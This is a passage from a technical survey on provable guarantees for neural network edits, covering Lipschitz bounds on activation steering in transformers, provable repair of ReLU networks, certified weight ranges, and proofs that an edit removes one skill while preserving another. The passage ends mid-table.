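A steering vector changes the stream at only one point, so the sum has a single term, which is the length of γv times the constants of all later blocks.

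The product can be much larger than the true constant, because the layers may not all amplify the same change by their maximum amounts. For example, let one matrix multiply the first entry of a vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and let the next matrix do the reverse. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Finding the exact constant of a large network is computationally hard. A later section covers exact results on steering for small networks.

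### Constants for transformer blocks

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) shows that attention has no Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose three positions hold the single numbers a, −a and 0, which serve as queries, keys and values. The last position attends equally to all three and outputs 0. A slight increase in the last number shifts attention towards a and away from −a. The output then changes about 67 times as much as the input when a is 10, and about 6,667 times as much when a is 100.

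Normalisation before each block removes this problem because it limits the length of the vectors that enter attention. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that for inputs of bounded size, attention's Lipschitz constant grows at most with the square root of the prompt's length. A prompt 100 times as long can therefore have a constant ten times as large. The paper also shows that the constant does grow this fast at reasonable lengths, and that a different bound, which doesn't depend on length, applies to very long prompts.

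For a whole layer, *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives the bound

(1 + N × A) × (1 + N × F)

where N, A and F are the constants of normalisation, attention and the feed-forward network. The 1s come from the connections that carry the stream past each block. The bound is therefore never below 1, even for a layer that in fact shrinks the change.

N can be large too. *ROAD* (2026) bounds it using the small constant that normalisation adds under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.00001 and no learned gain exceeds 1, N is at most about 316.

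### The bound for TinyLlama

Andric estimated these constants for TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, numbered from 0.

| Block | Attention | Feed-forward | Whole block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 570 | 1,100 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 1,300 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 120 | 1,500 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 100 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 260 | 1,900 | 490,000 |

The paper also tests an edit that multiplies the feed-forward output of block 15 by 0.33. On the prompts tried, this changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the final state by up to 42.23, about ten times as much.

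To see what the theorem would guarantee, we need the constants of the six later blocks, and Andric reports only the one for block 20. If the other five are about 180,000 each, like block 10, the bound is

4.26 × 180,000⁵ × 490,000 ≈ 4 × 10³².

Using the lowest constant in the table for those five blocks gives about 2 × 10³², and using the highest gives about 2 × 10³⁵. The bound is therefore at least 10³⁰ times the largest change observed.

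Even this number is not a guarantee for all inputs. The feed-forward constants hold only within a ball of radius 1, and a change of 4.26 can leave that ball. Also, 4.26 is only the largest change on the prompts tried. A steering vector would avoid this second problem because its length is fixed. Andric calls the Lipschitz property a modelling assumption for real transformers.

Andric's certificates are narrower still, because they hold only for recorded prompts. Each certificate covers a rebuilt copy of a block and records how far the copy's outputs differ from the original's on stored activations. It also includes cryptographic hashes so that others can check that they have the same files. The copies use the original weights, so the errors come only from numerical differences. For TinyLlama, the main set had four prompts totaling 90 tokens, and a harder set had ten prompts totaling 251 tokens.

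*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt naturally produces a given steered activation. Even recording the natural activations of every prompt would therefore not show how the later layers respond to steered activations.

The edit to block 15 was meant to make TinyLlama refuse harmful requests. According to a keyword check, the edited model refused three of 12 harmful requests, up from none, and still answered all 12 harmless ones. Neither result could have been predicted from a bound on how far the final state moves.

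### A tighter limit from normalisation

The final normalisation already gives a far smaller limit. As shown earlier for vectors added just before it, no change to the stream can move a logit by more than 2 × √d × g times the length of that logit's row in the output matrix, where d is the number of entries in the vector and g is the largest gain. TinyLlama's vectors have 2,048 entries, so with gains of 1 and a row of length 1, the limit is about 90. The estimated product of constants could give a smaller limit only for steering vectors shorter than about 10⁻³⁰, which would be lost in rounding when added.

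Normalisation also limits how far steering can move the vector before the last step. The input to every later block is normalised, so the block's output has a maximum length that holds for all prompts. Steering can change that output by at most twice this maximum, and these limits add across blocks instead of multiplying. If each of the 12 attention and feed-forward outputs after block 15 had a maximum length of 10,000, steering could move the final vector by at most 240,000 plus the length of γv. That is far smaller than 10³², but the limit of 90 on the logits would probably be tighter.

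The same reasoning gives a guarantee about behaviour on every prompt when the steering is extremely strong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as γ grows, the logits approach W × normalise(v), which doesn't depend on the prompt. The rest of the sum, h + R, has a maximum length M over all prompts. Once the length of γv reaches 100M, the sum points within about 0.6 degrees of v. With TinyLlama's width, normalisation gains of 1 and rows of W of length 1, every logit is then within about 0.45 of its limit. If one token's limiting logit exceeds all others by more than 0.9, a model that always picks the top token will pick that token on every prompt.

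This proof covers all prompts, but it describes a model whose output no longer depends on the prompt. In experiments with γ = 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for a vector meant to add joy, and "terror" and "destruction" for one meant to add evil.

### Training transformers with small constants

Another approach is to train a model whose constants are small from the start. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed normalisation and limited how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector, restoring the limit after every training step. They divided attention scores by d instead of √d, where d is here the length of a query or key. They also replaced each block's usual update with a weighted average,

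new h = (1 − 1/N) × h + (1/N) × block output

where N is now the number of layers. If every block has a constant of 1, this update does too, so the bound does not grow with depth.

The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
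| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

Matching the ordinary model's performance required looser limits on the weights, which multiplied across layers to give a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with limited weights was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. But small activations on a sample don't prove that every change has a small effect on the model.

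Even a bound of 10 allows a small change to move a single logit a lot. Newhouse and colleagues measure the size of a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so a change of size 0.01 could move the logits by 0.1 on this measure. If there are 50,000 logits and only one moves, the bound allows it to move by 22.

The trade-off was much milder on an easier task. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may have been poorly tuned.

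Follow-up work in 2026 has gone in other directions. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies which functions such models can represent. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified image models to a billion parameters, but those models don't use attention.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes text classifiers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 when distance is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Measuring distance this way avoids the problem that real prompts are isolated points in embedding space. However, the classifiers are convolutional networks, and the guarantee covers changes to the text, not vectors added inside the model.

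### Linear gains and quadratic losses

Other theories of steering reach stronger conclusions by making assumptions about the model. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, divide the possible answers to a query into aligned and misaligned ones. They assume that steering with strength r moves the vector that the output matrix reads by a distance λr. They also assume that moving this vector by one unit in the same direction raises every aligned answer's logit by at least Δ more than any misaligned answer's. It follows that

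new odds of an aligned answer ≥ old odds × e^(Δλr).

If an aligned answer starts with a probability of 25% and Δλr is 2, its probability rises to at least 71%. The increase is roughly linear in r at first, unless the starting probability is very low. The theorem in the main text leaves out a factor of ½ that appears in its proof, so it would give a lower bound of 95% in this example.

This would be a guarantee for all prompts if the same positive Δ and λ applied to every query, but the assumptions are stated for one query at a time. The researchers checked the separation between answers on three harmful instructions. They measured the distance between the average aligned answer and the average misaligned answer, while the theorem requires the smallest gap between any aligned and any misaligned answer. The final vector also cannot keep moving in proportion to r, because normalisation limits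 its length.

For queries unrelated to the steered behaviour, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering adds random noise to the logits of the T most likely tokens. From this they derive an upper limit on the probability of the correct answer. When r is small, the limit falls with the square of r. The result holds with probability 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for the typical case of T = 10.

An upper limit on ability can show that strong enough steering must cause some damage, but it cannot show that steering preserves the ability. With typical values from the paper's experiments, the limit drops below the unsteered probability only when the steering strength r exceeds a threshold between 2.4 and 4.7. In the paper's tests on Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the average behaviour from misaligned to aligned, with a modest loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

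There is a simpler reason to expect quadratic losses on average. When the steering vector is added just before the output matrix, with no normalisation in between, it shifts the logits by δ = γWv. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives an exact formula for this case. For small shifts, the KL divergence is about half the variance of δ over the model's predictions, so doubling the vector roughly quadruples the divergence.

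Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the same kind of law for the average prediction error of a simplified, perfectly trained model with no layers after the steering. A perfectly trained model is already at its minimum error, so the linear term disappears. They also found this U-shaped curve near γ = 0 in real language models. The curve describes an average over many contexts, and the probability of the correct token on a single prompt can still fall in proportion to γ.

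*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also derives that steering changes the log-odds between concepts linearly. The derivation assumes that the model represents concepts as nearly perpendicular directions, so the result too covers only activations that fit this assumption.

### How far the effect stays proportional

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how strong steering can be before its effect stops being linear. For one input, it measures the slope a, the curvature b and the third derivative c of the model's loss along the steering direction, and approximates

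change in loss ≈ aγ + bγ²/2 + cγ³/6.

The safe range ends where the sizes of the two correction terms add up to a chosen fraction of the linear term, usually a half. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = 6, that happens at γ = 0.22. At γ = 1, the correction terms add up to three times the linear term.

The post tested the estimate on eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs for each. Predicted and measured ranges correlated at between 0.49 and 0.80. In the median combination of model, layer and direction-finding method, the effect was no longer linear on 92% of inputs at γ = 1. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the curvature depends mostly on the layers after the steering and much less on the behaviour the researcher wants to produce.

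The formula has to be recalculated for every input, and even then it is only an approximation, because it ignores all terms beyond the cubic one. Taylor's theorem would give a guaranteed bound for that input if someone could bound the third derivative over the whole range from 0 to γ, instead of measuring it only at 0. Doing this for a transformer would again require bounds on all the later layers.

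A steering strength within the linear range can also work poorly. In the post's test of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, the strength calculated from the formula removed less of that knowledge and reduced the model's general ability more than a standard setting, which was 3 to 54 times as strong.

### Choosing the least disturbing change

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the change that disturbs other features least. Their method, COAST, rescales an activation h to length 1 and replaces it with a vector x, also of length 1, that has a chosen dot product with the target direction. Among all such vectors, it minimises

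damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

and then restores the original length. Σ records which directions are common in activations from a reference text, much like the matrix C in ROME. The damage is the average squared change in the dot product with those reference activations.

In this example, h = (1, 0, 0), the target direction is (0, 0, 1), and the steered vector must have a dot product of 0.6 with the target direction. The features to protect are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Rotating h straight towards the target gives the first option below. The other option also moves h along the second axis.

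| | x = (0.80, 0, 0.60) | x = (0.69, −0.40, 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Change along (1, 0, 0) | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Change along (0, 0.6, 0.8) | +0.48 | +0.24 |
| Sum of squared changes | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The second option has a lower total but changes the first feature more. Minimising an average therefore does not limit the damage to any particular feature.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, their procedure reaches the minimum. The procedure can be run on the activation from any input, so in that sense the result covers all prompts. But the result only shows that no other allowed x does less damage on this measure at the steered layer. Later layers can still magnify whatever change remains.

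In tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure of damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. When both methods steered equally well, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than simply adding a vector. These results come from test questions and are not guaranteed to hold for other prompts. A later section covers how researchers measure such side effects.

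## What do methods for provable network repair guarantee?

Provable repair starts from a requirement on the network's outputs, whereas the bounds on steering start from a chosen edit and limit how far it can move the outputs. A developer states the requirement, and a solver searches for an edit that meets it. If the solver finds one, the edited network is guaranteed to meet the requirement for every input in a stated region.

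*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) defines a problem in which the developer supplies a network, a region of inputs and linear constraints on the output, such as "the score for class 3 is higher than every other score". The region is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a line segment, a triangle or a box. The solver has to find a small change to the weights that makes the network's output satisfy the constraints at every point in the region. In an easier version, point repair, the developer supplies a finite list of inputs instead of a region, and the guarantee covers only those inputs.

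### Splitting the network in two

Repair is difficult because changing a weight in a ReLU network changes the linear formula inside a piece and can move the boundaries between pieces. The problem is NP-hard even when only one layer may change, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by making two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps its original weights and determines which ReLUs are on. The value copy computes the answer, but its neurons are on or off according to the matching neurons in the activation copy. The pair initially gives the same outputs as the original network. The repair then changes one layer of the value copy.

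Since the activation copy never changes, the linear pieces stay where they were. At any given input, the output is a linear function of the weights in the changed layer. Inside each piece, the output is also linear in the input, so it satisfies the constraints everywhere if it satisfies them at the corners. Finding the smallest weight change that repairs the network is therefore a linear program with a finite list of constraints, and standard solvers handle such problems efficiently. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer of the value copy can satisfy the constraints.

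For inputs between 0 and 2, their example network computes

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The network's output y has two linear pieces. It is −x up to x = 1, and −1 after that. Suppose y must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Let w be the first neuron's weight in the value copy, and let the second neuron return sx + t when it is on. Originally, w = 1, s = 1 and t = −1.

| Corner | Output | Before the repair | With w = 0.8 |
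|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5w | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 1, left piece | −w | −1 | −0.8 |
| 1, right piece | −w + s + t | −1 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1.5w + 1.5s + t | −1 | −0.7 |

The corner at 0.5 requires w to be at least 0.8, and the left piece's corner at 1 requires it to be at most 0.8. So w must be exactly 0.8, and s and t can stay as they were. These four checks prove the claim for all inputs between 0.5 and 1.5.

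The point x = 1 appears twice because the two pieces no longer have to meet there. If the repair had changed s to 2, the second neuron would still switch on at x = 1, but with value 1 instead of 0, so the output would jump. In an ordinary network, the same change would make the neuron switch on at x = 0.5.

The repair also changes the output outside the region. It adds 0.2x for every positive x, so at x = 2 the output rises from −1 to −0.6. Minimising the weight change tends to keep such effects small, but the guarantee doesn't limit them.

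### What the first repairs cost

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters that was 96.5% accurate on clean images but only 19.5% accurate on foggy ones. They drew 100 lines, each from a clean image to a foggy version of it, and required the correct label at every point on each line. The repair took 11 minutes and involved 16,024 corners. Accuracy rose by 42.9 percentage points on a test set of foggy images and fell by 2.4 points on clean ones. With the better of two settings, fine-tuning (further training on examples) took under two seconds, gained 60.0 points on foggy images and lost 3.2 on clean ones. Unlike the repair, it came with no proof that every point on the lines gets the correct label.

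They also repaired SqueezeNet, a photo classifier with 727,626 parameters, on individual images. The largest test used 752 photos of a kind that image classifiers often get wrong, and SqueezeNet had classified 18.6% of them correctly. The solver found a repair for seven of the ten layers they tried, proved that two others had none, and ran out of time on one. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 5.3 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by at least 13.4 points.

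A third network, from the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance system, has 13,350 parameters and takes five numbers as input. It sometimes broke a safety rule. The method took 21 seconds to repair it on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space. Afterwards, the network still followed the rule on all 5,466 sampled inputs where it had followed it before. On 5,466 other inputs where it had broken the rule, it still did so on 290. The proof covers only the ten slices, which fill none of the volume of the five-dimensional input space, so it doesn't rule out these failures.

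The slices were necessary because the method lists every linear piece in the region. In theory, the number of pieces grows roughly as mⁿ for a network with m neurons and a region with n dimensions. With 300 neurons, that is about 90,000 pieces on a plane and about 2.4 trillion in five dimensions.

### Adding a patch to one piece

In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) leave the original network unchanged and add a small patch network to its output. Their method, REASSURE, finds the linear piece that contains a faulty input and uses a linear program to find the smallest linear correction that fixes the whole piece. A "support" network, which equals 1 on the piece and falls to 0 just outside it, switches the correction off elsewhere.

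In the example above, suppose the output only has to be at least −0.8 on the piece from 1 to 2, where it is −1. The smallest correction is +0.2. A parameter γ sets how quickly the patch fades. With γ = 10, it fades over a distance of 0.1:

| x | Original output | Patch | Repaired output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 0.95 | −0.95 | +0.10 | −0.85 |
| 1.00 | −1.00 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
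| 1.50 | −1.00 | +0.20 | −0.80 |

The output stays continuous only because the patch also affects a thin strip outside the piece. A larger γ makes the strip narrower and the slope across it steeper.

Fu and Li prove three things about a single patch when γ is large enough. Pieces that don't touch the patched one keep exactly their old outputs. Neighbouring pieces that already met the specification still meet it. No other ReLU network that is linear on the patched piece and meets the specification there has a smaller maximum change in output over all inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead minimise the change in the weights. Behaviour in the strip that the specification doesn't cover can still change.

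The next table compares the two methods' effects on overall accuracy in Fu and Li's experiments. HCAS is a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. The photo classifier, a modified AlexNet, has about 60 million parameters.

| Repair | Original accuracy | Fu and Li | Sotoudeh and Thakur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 digit images | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| 87 faulty pieces in HCAS | 97.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% |
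| 50 photos | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

Both methods fixed every listed fault, and patching all 87 pieces of HCAS took 2.5 seconds. The 100 faulty digit images came from the test set of 10,000, so fixing them accounts for the whole one-point rise to 99.0%, and the rise is not evidence of wider improvement. For the photos, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late hidden layer to save computation, so the locality guarantee applies to that layer's activations rather than to the photos themselves.

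### Patches that conflict

In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) dispute the claim in Fu and Li's title that their method, REASSURE, is sound. If two inputs in the same piece have conflicting requirements, REASSURE returns a wrong network instead of reporting failure. If two neighbouring pieces have different requirements, the output on their shared boundary can violate both. The proof for a single patch therefore doesn't cover every combination of patches.

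They also repaired a classifier with 89,610 parameters so that it got 100 foggy digits right, then tested it on 9,000 others to see how well the repair generalized. The lookup table in the comparison stores only the right answers for the 100 images.

| Method | Gain on other foggy digits | Loss on clean digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 31.5 points | 1.3 points | 5 s |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 23.3 points | 2.1 points | 187 s |
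| Fu and Li | 0 | 0 | 490 s |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 s |

By these measures, the patches did no better than the lookup table. They cover the entire piece around each image, but the pieces were evidently too small to contain any of the other foggy digits the network got wrong. The triggered edits to language models described earlier have the same problem when their trigger regions are too narrow to include paraphrases.

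Patches also make the network larger. Repairing 500 pieces of a deeper digit classifier increased its size from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million, and classifying one image then took a minute.

### Moving the pieces instead

Tao and colleagues keep the original architecture and change only its weights and biases. In an ordinary network, fixing the outputs at the corners of a region doesn't guarantee the outputs inside it, because the output can bend between the corners. In one of their examples, the output had to stay between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. After the network was repaired at the two ends, its outputs at those points were 0.35 and 0.4, but its output at x = 2 was 0.53.

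Their solution is to move the bends out of the region. They fix an on-off pattern for the ReLUs and require every corner of the region to produce that pattern. The whole region then lies inside one linear piece of the edited network, so checking its corners is enough. These requirements are linear if the solver changes the weights of one layer at a time, together with the biases of that layer and later ones. For the earlier example, one such repair is

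y = −ReLU(0.4x) + ReLU(x − 1.5) − 0.2,

which runs in a straight line from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at x = 1.5. It changes three numbers, whereas the two-copy repair changed one.

This method doesn't have to list the network's existing pieces, so it can handle regions with more dimensions. Tao and colleagues divided the whole valid input space of the same ACAS Xu network into 27,600 small polytopes and repaired all of them in 102 seconds. On every valid input, the repaired network provably satisfies all five safety rules that apply to it.

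A smaller repair of the same network, which covered 24 boxes and took 56 seconds, caused new violations outside the region. Of about 284 million sampled inputs that had satisfied the rules before the repair, 0.6%, or about 1.7 million, violated them afterwards.

### Bounding the outputs without listing corners

There can also be too many corners to list. A box around an image with 784 pixels has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236. Tao and Thakur's *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024) avoids listing them by using upper and lower bounds that depend on the new weights.

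Suppose an input x lies between 1 and 3 and a neuron multiplies it by an adjustable weight w. The largest possible product is 3w if w is positive and w if w is negative, so an upper bound v is valid whenever v ≥ w and v ≥ 3w. Both conditions are linear, so a solver can choose w and v together. After a ReLU, the new upper bound must be at least v and at least 0. The method passes bounds like these through the remaining layers and requires the final bounds to lie within the allowed outputs. In layers after the first edited one, the solver can adjust only the biases, because multiplying an unknown weight by an unknown bound would not be linear.

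The bounds may be looser than the true range of outputs, so the method is sound but can miss a repair that exists. It repaired all 423 cases in which a network from a 2022 verification competition violated a single property, each within 45 seconds. When a network had to satisfy all its listed properties at once, the method repaired 62 of 66 cases. Under the same time limits, fine-tuning until a verifier approved the result repaired at most 185 of the 423 cases and 48 of the 66. The competition supplies no data for measuring how much these repairs reduced accuracy.

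Tao and Thakur tested repair on an image classifier with 17.2 million parameters. They required the right label for each of 50 misclassified foggy images and for every variant in which each pixel changed by at most half a brightness level out of 255. The repair succeeded for all 50 images in 88 seconds, and overall accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.3%.

### Repairing transformers

The same method also works on a 12-layer BERT, a transformer used here to classify sentences as positive or negative. Tao and Thakur required the answer to be correct whenever each number in a sentence's input changes by up to 0.0001. After the edit, this guarantee held for all 66 sentences in the set, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5%. But a verifier had already certified 60 of the 66 before the edit, so the experiment is a weak test of repair. The allowed changes are also so small that the guarantee for each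 sentence is unlikely to cover any other real sentence.

*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) edits large language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, but with a different kind of guarantee, which constrains how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. For example, a small Llama model misjudged the sentiment of a sentence. Tao and Thakur edited it so that the words influencing its answer matched those in a larger model, and its answer became correct. The constraints hold only at the listed inputs, and the paper leaves extending them to regions for future work.

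Even with a larger model, the region would have to be described mathematically. "Every aircraft approaching from the left within this distance" can be written as a box of numbers, but researchers don't know how to write "every request for help with a weapon" as a polytope in any space.

### Certifying a set of weights

A repair proof applies to one fixed set of weights, so any later training invalidates it. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead set a lower and an upper limit for each weight and certify every combination of weights within those limits. After any later update, the developer moves each weight outside its limits back to the nearer limit. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

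For example, suppose a model's score for the correct answer on some input is 2a − b, and the answer is right when the score is positive. If a can range from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from 0.6 to 1.4, the lowest possible score is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, so the answer is right for every setting in these ranges. If training would set a to 0.5 and b to 1.3, the developer raises a to 0.8, the lowest allowed value, and the score is 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3.

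In a deeper network, the method passes such ranges through each layer to find the worst possible output for each example. It then enlarges the box with gradient steps while keeping the worst-case average accuracy above a chosen level, and rechecks the final box.

The guarantee holds for every setting in the box, but only for an average over inputs, which is estimated from a sample. An update could therefore change the answer on any particular input. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying 90% accuracy requires a worst-case average of at least 93.9% on the sample. The margin is valid only if the examples are independent of the choice of box.

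A box that protects old skills can limit how well a model learns new ones. In a test on handwritten digits, a model first learned two digits and then two more. With a plain box, accuracy on the second pair was 20%. It rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from the second task to decide which weights to leave free, and froze the other 82.5% of the weights.

The ranges also grow looser with depth, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. In the experiments with a pretrained image network and with text embeddings from companies such as OpenAI, later training changed only a final linear layer. The text guarantees are for hate-speech and sentiment classifiers built on those embeddings, and the language models that produced the embeddings never changed.

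## Can a proof show that an edit removes one skill and keeps another?

Researchers have proved that an edit removes one skill and keeps another for small networks and simple skills. Uddin and colleagues start with an edit that a developer has already chosen, such as ablating a few neurons, and try to prove that it removed one skill and preserved another for every input in a region. Repair methods instead search for an edit that meets a requirement.

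### Removal and preservation as claims

In this framework, each skill has its own output score, and the skill is present wherever that score is positive. An edit removes skill A if the edited network's score for A is zero or negative everywhere in a region where the original score was positive. It preserves skill B if B's score is still positive throughout one region and still zero or negative throughout another.

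To prove a claim about a region, a program searches the region for a counterexample. The certificate is a proof that none exists. If a claim holds in two regions, it holds in their union, so a developer can cover a large region piece by piece.

The certified radius measures how far the region can grow on every side before the claim fails. In the earlier network, ablating neuron u leaves a score of 20 × ReLU(x + y − 1.9) − 1. Suppose the claim is that the skill is gone wherever both inputs lie between 0.6 and 0.9. The skill returns once x + y exceeds 1.95, so the square can grow until its upper corner reaches (0.975, 0.975), which gives a radius of 0.075.

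The program finds this number by bisection. A claim that holds on a large region also holds on every smaller region inside it, so each answer rules out half of the remaining range. In this example, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 all fail and 0.0625 succeeds, so the program next tries the midpoint of 0.0625 and 0.125. Starting from a maximum of 1, the program needs at most 12 queries to find the radius to within 0.001.

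### Exact proofs with a solver

Uddin and colleagues use two kinds of prover. The first is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. They convert every weight to an exact fraction and write each ReLU as two cases, "the input is positive" and "it is not". They then use the solver to search the region for an input that violates the claim. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists. For ReLU networks, this method is sound and complete if the solver finishes in time.

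For a transformer, they want a claim to cover every possible sequence of tokens, plus small changes (noise) to each number in the embedding vectors. Treating each choice of token as a separate case took too long at every size they tried, so they let each position hold any weighted average of the token embeddings. If the only tokens had embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the allowed inputs would also include (0.5, 0.5), which no prompt produces. A proof for all the averages covers the real tokens too. But if the claim fails only at an average such as (0.5, 0.5), the solver cannot prove it, even though it is true for every real prompt.

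The solver checks exact models, but calculations are rounded when the models run. Uddin and colleagues estimate that their rounded and exact models differ by about 10⁻¹³, so they prove slightly stronger claims, for example that a score is at most −10⁻⁹ instead of at most 0. Without such a margin, a proof may not hold for the rounded model. They constructed a claim that the solver proves but the rounded model violates, by about 10⁻¹⁶, on roughly a quarter of the region.

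### Bound propagation for ordinary transformers

The solver cannot represent softmax or layer normalisation exactly, because they involve exponentials and division. For these, Uddin and colleagues use CROWN, which encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines and passes the resulting bounds through the network.

Bounding with straight lines is often tighter than bounding each term's range separately, because the lines let terms cancel. Suppose z lies between −1 and 3, and we want an upper bound on ReLU(z) − 0.75z. The first term is at most 3 and the second at most 0.75, so bounding them separately gives 3.75. But on this range ReLU(z) is at most 0.75z + 0.75. Replacing ReLU(z) with that line cancels the z terms and gives a bound of 0.75, which is the true maximum.

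CROWN is sound but incomplete, so a radius it certifies may be smaller than the true one. To bound the gap, Uddin and colleagues also run an attack that uses gradients to search for a violation. The true radius lies between the largest one CROWN certifies and the smallest one at which the attack succeeds. On a toy ReLU network, CROWN's radii matched the solver's exact ones. This is a useful check on the software, but it doesn't show that CROWN's bounds are tight for softmax.

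### Results on six networks

The skills are rules that a program can check, such as whether the input contains more « marks than » marks. The table shows the certified radii. "Numbers varied" is how many input numbers can change at once, and "at least" usually means the search stopped at its preset maximum.

| Network | Prover | Numbers varied | Removal of A | Preservation of B | B before the edit |
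|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, skills separate | Solver | 2 | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 | 0.0996 |
| Toy, skills entangled | Solver | 2 | at least 0.6 | 0.0961 | 0.0961 |
| Deeper ReLU network | Solver | 3 | at least 0.5 | 0.0742 | 0.0938 |
| Gate transformer | Solver | 48 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 | 0.0344 |
| Modular adder | Solver | 40 | at least 0.05 | at least 0.002 | not reported |
| Softmax transformer | CROWN | 448 | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 | not reported |

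A preservation radius near 0.1 is almost the best possible for the toy networks. Skill B should be present when one input exceeds 0.5, and the claim covers values of 0.6 and above, so a network that follows the rule perfectly would have a radius of 0.1.

The gate transformer is a small model built from threshold gates that the solver can represent. Its skill A depends on one attention head and three feed-forward neurons together. Switching off only the attention heads, or only the feed-forward part, left the skill working. Switching off all four components provably removed it for every token sequence. Skill B survived, but it tolerates only about a third as much noise as before. The removal of skill A and the survival of skill B both hold for noise up to 0.0125.

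The softmax transformer, which has two layers, four attention heads and a width of 64, is closest to an ordinary language model. After the edit, accuracy on A fell to chance and accuracy on B was 100%. CROWN certified removal up to a radius of 0.0091, and the attack first succeeded at 0.03. For the two preservation claims, attacks succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1, so CROWN may underestimate those radii by a factor of six to ten.

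Uddin and colleagues could not find a separate set of heads or neurons responsible for skill A in this model. Their edit instead blocks attention to certain input positions, which would help only a developer who knows where the relevant tokens will appear.

### How large a network the provers can handle

Uddin and colleagues measured how large a model can get before exact proof becomes impractical. They ran the solver on one claim about unedited gate transformers of different sizes, with a limit of 300 seconds.

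| Width | Attention heads | Tokens | Time without noise | Time with noise of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 32 s | 155 s |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 40 s | 230 s |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | no proof | no proof |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 31 s | over 300 s |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 120 s | over 300 s |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | over 300 s | over 300 s |

With eight tokens and a width of 8, the region of averaged embeddings was too loose for a proof. At higher noise levels, the solver still had no answer for the largest model after 30 minutes. Faster computers would move these limits only slightly, because the solver's work can double with each added ReLU. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK* that exact verification is NP-complete and that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius of at least a fixed fraction of the true one.

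CROWN handled about nine times as many varying numbers as the solver, but its bounds also become loose in larger models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several provers on unedited, pretrained transformers. They measured how often a prover could show that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when the embeddings change slightly. The last column shows how often an attack found no violation. The head can't keep attending most to the same token more often than that.

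| Model and layer (counting from 0) | Allowed change | CROWN | Zhang and colleagues' method | No violation found |
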